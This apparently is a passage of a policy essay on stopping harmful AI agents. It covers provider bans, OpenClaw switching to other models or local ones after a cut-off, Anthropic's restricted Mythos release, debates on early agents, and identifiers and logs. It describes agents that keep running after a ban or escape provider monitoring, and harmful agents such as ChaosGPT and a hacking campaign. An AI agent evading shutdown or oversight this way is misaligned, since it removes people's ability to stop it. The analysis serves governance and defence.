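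An agent on a closed model cannot make new decisions once its requests to the model fail, but programs it has already started may keep running. For example, the OpenClaw agent Ash left two background scripts running that did not need the model. Closing GTG-1002's accounts likewise did not remove the ways back into victims' networks that the hackers had set up.

Whether a provider recognises a harmful agent depends on what the agent's requests contain. ChaosGPT's requests included an order to destroy humanity, but a single conversation with Kumma might not have shown that the provider's customer sold toys. MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers, so each might have received only part of the evidence.

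Providers have acted quickly when a case was embarrassing. OpenAI, for example, suspended FoloToy a day after the report on its bear came out. There is no record of action against ChaosGPT's operator, perhaps because the agent did little. The more evidence a provider requires before a ban, the fewer innocent customers it will cut off, but the longer a harmful agent can keep running.

How much a late ban achieves depends on the kind of harm. A ban on the tenth day of a 30-day spam campaign prevents about two-thirds of the messages, but a ban one minute after an agent publishes someone's medical records prevents almost none of the harm. MJ Rathbun's attack took two hours, and GTG-1002 had stolen data before it lost access.

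### Replacing the model

Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose between providers. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for routine work, supported only OpenAI's models. If OpenAI cut off HubSpot's access, Breeze agents would stop working until HubSpot adapted the product to another provider's model.

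But their index describes finished products that people can use without software skills, and it stops at the end of 2025, a few weeks after Steinberger first published OpenClaw. Hobbyists' agents are much easier to switch to another model. According to OpenSkyNet's *Model Failover*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw responds to a failure by first trying the operator's other keys or logins for the same provider, then moving to the next model on the operator's list. This keeps an assistant working through an outage, but it could also keep an agent running after a provider closes the operator's account, before the operator has noticed the ban.

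Many people already run OpenClaw on other companies' models. OpenRouter is a service that sells access to hundreds of models through one account. In early December 2026, its page *OpenClaw* listed 504 models people had used with the program. Nine of the month's top ten came from StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and NVIDIA. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was tenth, with 125 billion of the top ten's 8.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.5%. No model from Anthropic or Google made the top ten.

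These figures probably overstate the move away from the big American providers. People choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, and the ranking omits operators who connect OpenClaw directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. A few heavily used agents can also use more tokens than thousands of lightly used ones. OpenRouter cautions in *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* that its rankings reflect adoption, not quality.

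A model from a less familiar company may also be closed. OpenRouter describes MiniMax M3.1 Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as open, but does not say this of StepFun's Step 5 Preview, the most popular model on the list. The investor Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens in one 2026 snapshot of all OpenRouter use, not only use by agents.

An operator who uses an open model through OpenRouter still sends every request to a company that can refuse it. Unlike with a closed model, though, any other company can host the same weights, so the operator can move the agent without losing any ability. Stopping the agent would require every host to refuse its requests.

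The operator can also avoid hosts by running a model on their own computer. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to connect OpenClaw to one. The settings still include an API key field, but in NVIDIA's example "any non-empty placeholder works" because there is no account to bill or close.

### What the agent loses

Home computers limit the choice of model. NVIDIA recommends a Qwen model with 27 billion weights for graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes, or nearly 60 cards with 24 gigabytes each. An operator who moves to a rented copy of a large open model therefore loses much less capability than one who runs a model at home.

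The troubleshooting list in OpenClaw's guide to local models covers models that are too slow, run out of memory or write a tool call as ordinary text. In the last case the framework has nothing to execute, as happened with Vicuna in 2023. OpenClaw Lab's *Local Models*, a third-party guide, suggests using a local model for most work and Claude when a task is too hard for it. An operator who did this would still depend on Anthropic, but only for the hard tasks.

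A small loss of reliability matters more in longer tasks. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*.

| Reliability of each step | Task of 5 steps | Task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 97% | 86% | 22% |

Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller. The calculation still suggests that switching models would disrupt a long break-in at a well-defended company more than the writing of an insulting article. A cut-off therefore hinders difficult kinds of harm more than easy ones, but only until a replacement model is good enough for the difficult work.

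### Claude Mythos and restricted access

Withholding a model removes most of the need to find and ban harmful agents. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker with the model could have looked for the same flaws. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

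About 50 organisations had access at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. These came from over 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

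The restriction also kept the model from people who could have used it for defence. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need such abilities to protect themselves, but only its 200 or so partners had access. The company wanted to release such models more widely, but wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

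About a week later, Anthropic opened a new model, Claude Fable 5, to all users and gave Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. Anthropic said in a statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

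The order affected partners differently. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, still had the Preview version a week later. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. By June 27, the government had agreed to let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). A defender that relies on a closed model can therefore lose access to it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

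By November, Anthropic was selling the public a version of its restricted model, Mythos 5.2. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory listing, reports that this public version, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model but extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply to use Mythos for security or life-science work, but not for general software development. On November 30, Anthropic extended Mythos access to verified security teams in the US public sector, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

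Anthropic now lets the public build agents on Fable 5.2, relying on safeguards around the model instead of withholding it. The earlier months of restricted access gave partners time to repair their software and Anthropic time to build those safeguards. While it lasts, withholding a model protects better than closing accounts because attackers have nothing to build on. But withholding works only if every partner keeps its access secure, and criminals have already used a company's stolen AI key to attack others.

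### Whether early public agents help safety

Restricted release keeps the strongest models away from most people who build agents. In 2023, several writers argued that it was still useful for the public to build agents on weaker models.

Zvi Mowshowitz wanted people to discover the problems gradually, instead of meeting very capable agents all at once. In *On AutoGPT*, he also suggested testing agents in online games to see whether they would try to take over the game world. He predicted that by the end of 2023, people would release agents on the internet that nobody could control or shut down. Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT were not such agents, because their operators could stop them by closing a program.

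In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd warned that anyone would be able to start a harmful agent, and that attacking is easier than defending. He was also hopeful, because the agents received their goals and reasoned in English, so people could read their plans. He later commented that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. Models had needed special training to reason well step by step, and agents had struggled to read web pages without vision.

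In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had helped start the testing group ARC Evals, made a more detailed case for learning about agents early. He encouraged the group to publish more of its tests and results, even if these helped people build better agents. He argued that an agent framework divides a job into steps people can understand, and that if it also lets a weaker model do the job, developers can reach the same ability without training a larger model that is harder to inspect.

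Christiano was also worried about an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on models, and if they spent only millions on agents, a small extra investment could later produce a large jump in ability. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be gone. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be about twice as valuable once AI was very powerful. If *c* is the number of days recovered and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a present one, the net gain in present days is

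*c* × *v* − 1.

With *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the gain is zero. Christiano considered values of *c* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, which give results from a loss of 1 day to a gain of 0.8 days. He tentatively thought better agents were good overall, but he would have hesitated to speed them up deliberately. He was more confident about sharing information on what models can do, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the downsides. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* goes further and recommends more support for developing such agents.

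A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubted that agents would keep working in readable steps. The commenter expected companies to train them directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make the agents hard to check. Christiano replied that readable reasoning and tool use were already improving models' results, and that he expected training on whole tasks to add little.

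Developers now train models specifically to work as coding agents, which supports the critic's view on training. But Christiano was right that some of the work would remain readable. A model still has to propose each tool call in a form that a framework can execute, so the operator can record or block the call even if the reasoning behind it is hard to follow.

Another commenter thought that the value of early work depended on what people would have done anyway. Testing something like ChaosGPT in a controlled setting is useful if somebody is about to build it, but building a better version that nobody else would have tried is probably a bad idea. It is often impossible to know in advance which case applies.

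Christiano's argument therefore supports publishing test results more than it supports publishing Auto-GPT. Governments and developers can learn about an agent's abilities from a test without everyone getting a copy of the agent. But few tests would have revealed as much as OpenClaw's users did about what happens when thousands of people connect agents to their own email.

Weak early agents can also lead people to underestimate later ones. One reader of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* became less worried about GPT-4 and its successors because ChaosGPT planned so badly. ChaosGPT's poor planning was reasonable evidence about agents in 2023, but weak evidence of what the same software could do with a better model.

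### Identifiers and activity logs

People can learn from public agents, or stop them, only if they can tell what the agents are doing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows a website or a person that an agent is involved, and which one. Monitoring may let someone intervene while the agent is working, and a log helps investigators afterwards. Unlike a watermark in an image or text, an identifier also covers what an agent does through outside tools and services.

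*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Knowing the operator's identity would have been more useful to Shambaugh than knowing the developer's. An identifier could have helped him without making the operator's name public if it had contained a code that GitHub or the model's provider could match to a customer account.

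OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website. The website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published, which makes the agent's identity hard to fake. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 they studied that did this. Seven published fixed names and network addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21 of the 30, the developers did not document that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

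Logs are useful only if someone can understand them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a paper by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, which notes that an agent may produce thousands of words for each action. At 2,000 words per action, a run of 50 actions would produce 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. The model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached a decision, so a log of tool calls and their results is more reliable evidence.

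All these measures are harder to apply to an agent on a private machine. OpenClaw saves its transcripts on the operator's computer, where the operator can edit or delete them. The operator can also remove an identifier from the code. Most agents don't sign their requests, so a missing signature proves little. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser from a home connection can look like a person.

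If the agent uses a closed model, the provider at least has a record of its requests. If it uses an open model on a rented computer, the rental company knows who is paying and could require customers to keep logs. Chan and colleagues consider what role such hardware and software suppliers could play. But if the model runs on the operator's own graphics card, no outside company handles the requests, and the evidence comes mainly from the websites and people the agent contacts.

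Herd thought the world would eventually need strong global monitoring, "including breaking all encryption", to prevent hostile AI agents. A reader objected that this would break the internet without solving the problem. The reader suggested that OpenAI monitor its own models and that independent security companies develop defences against agents built on public models.
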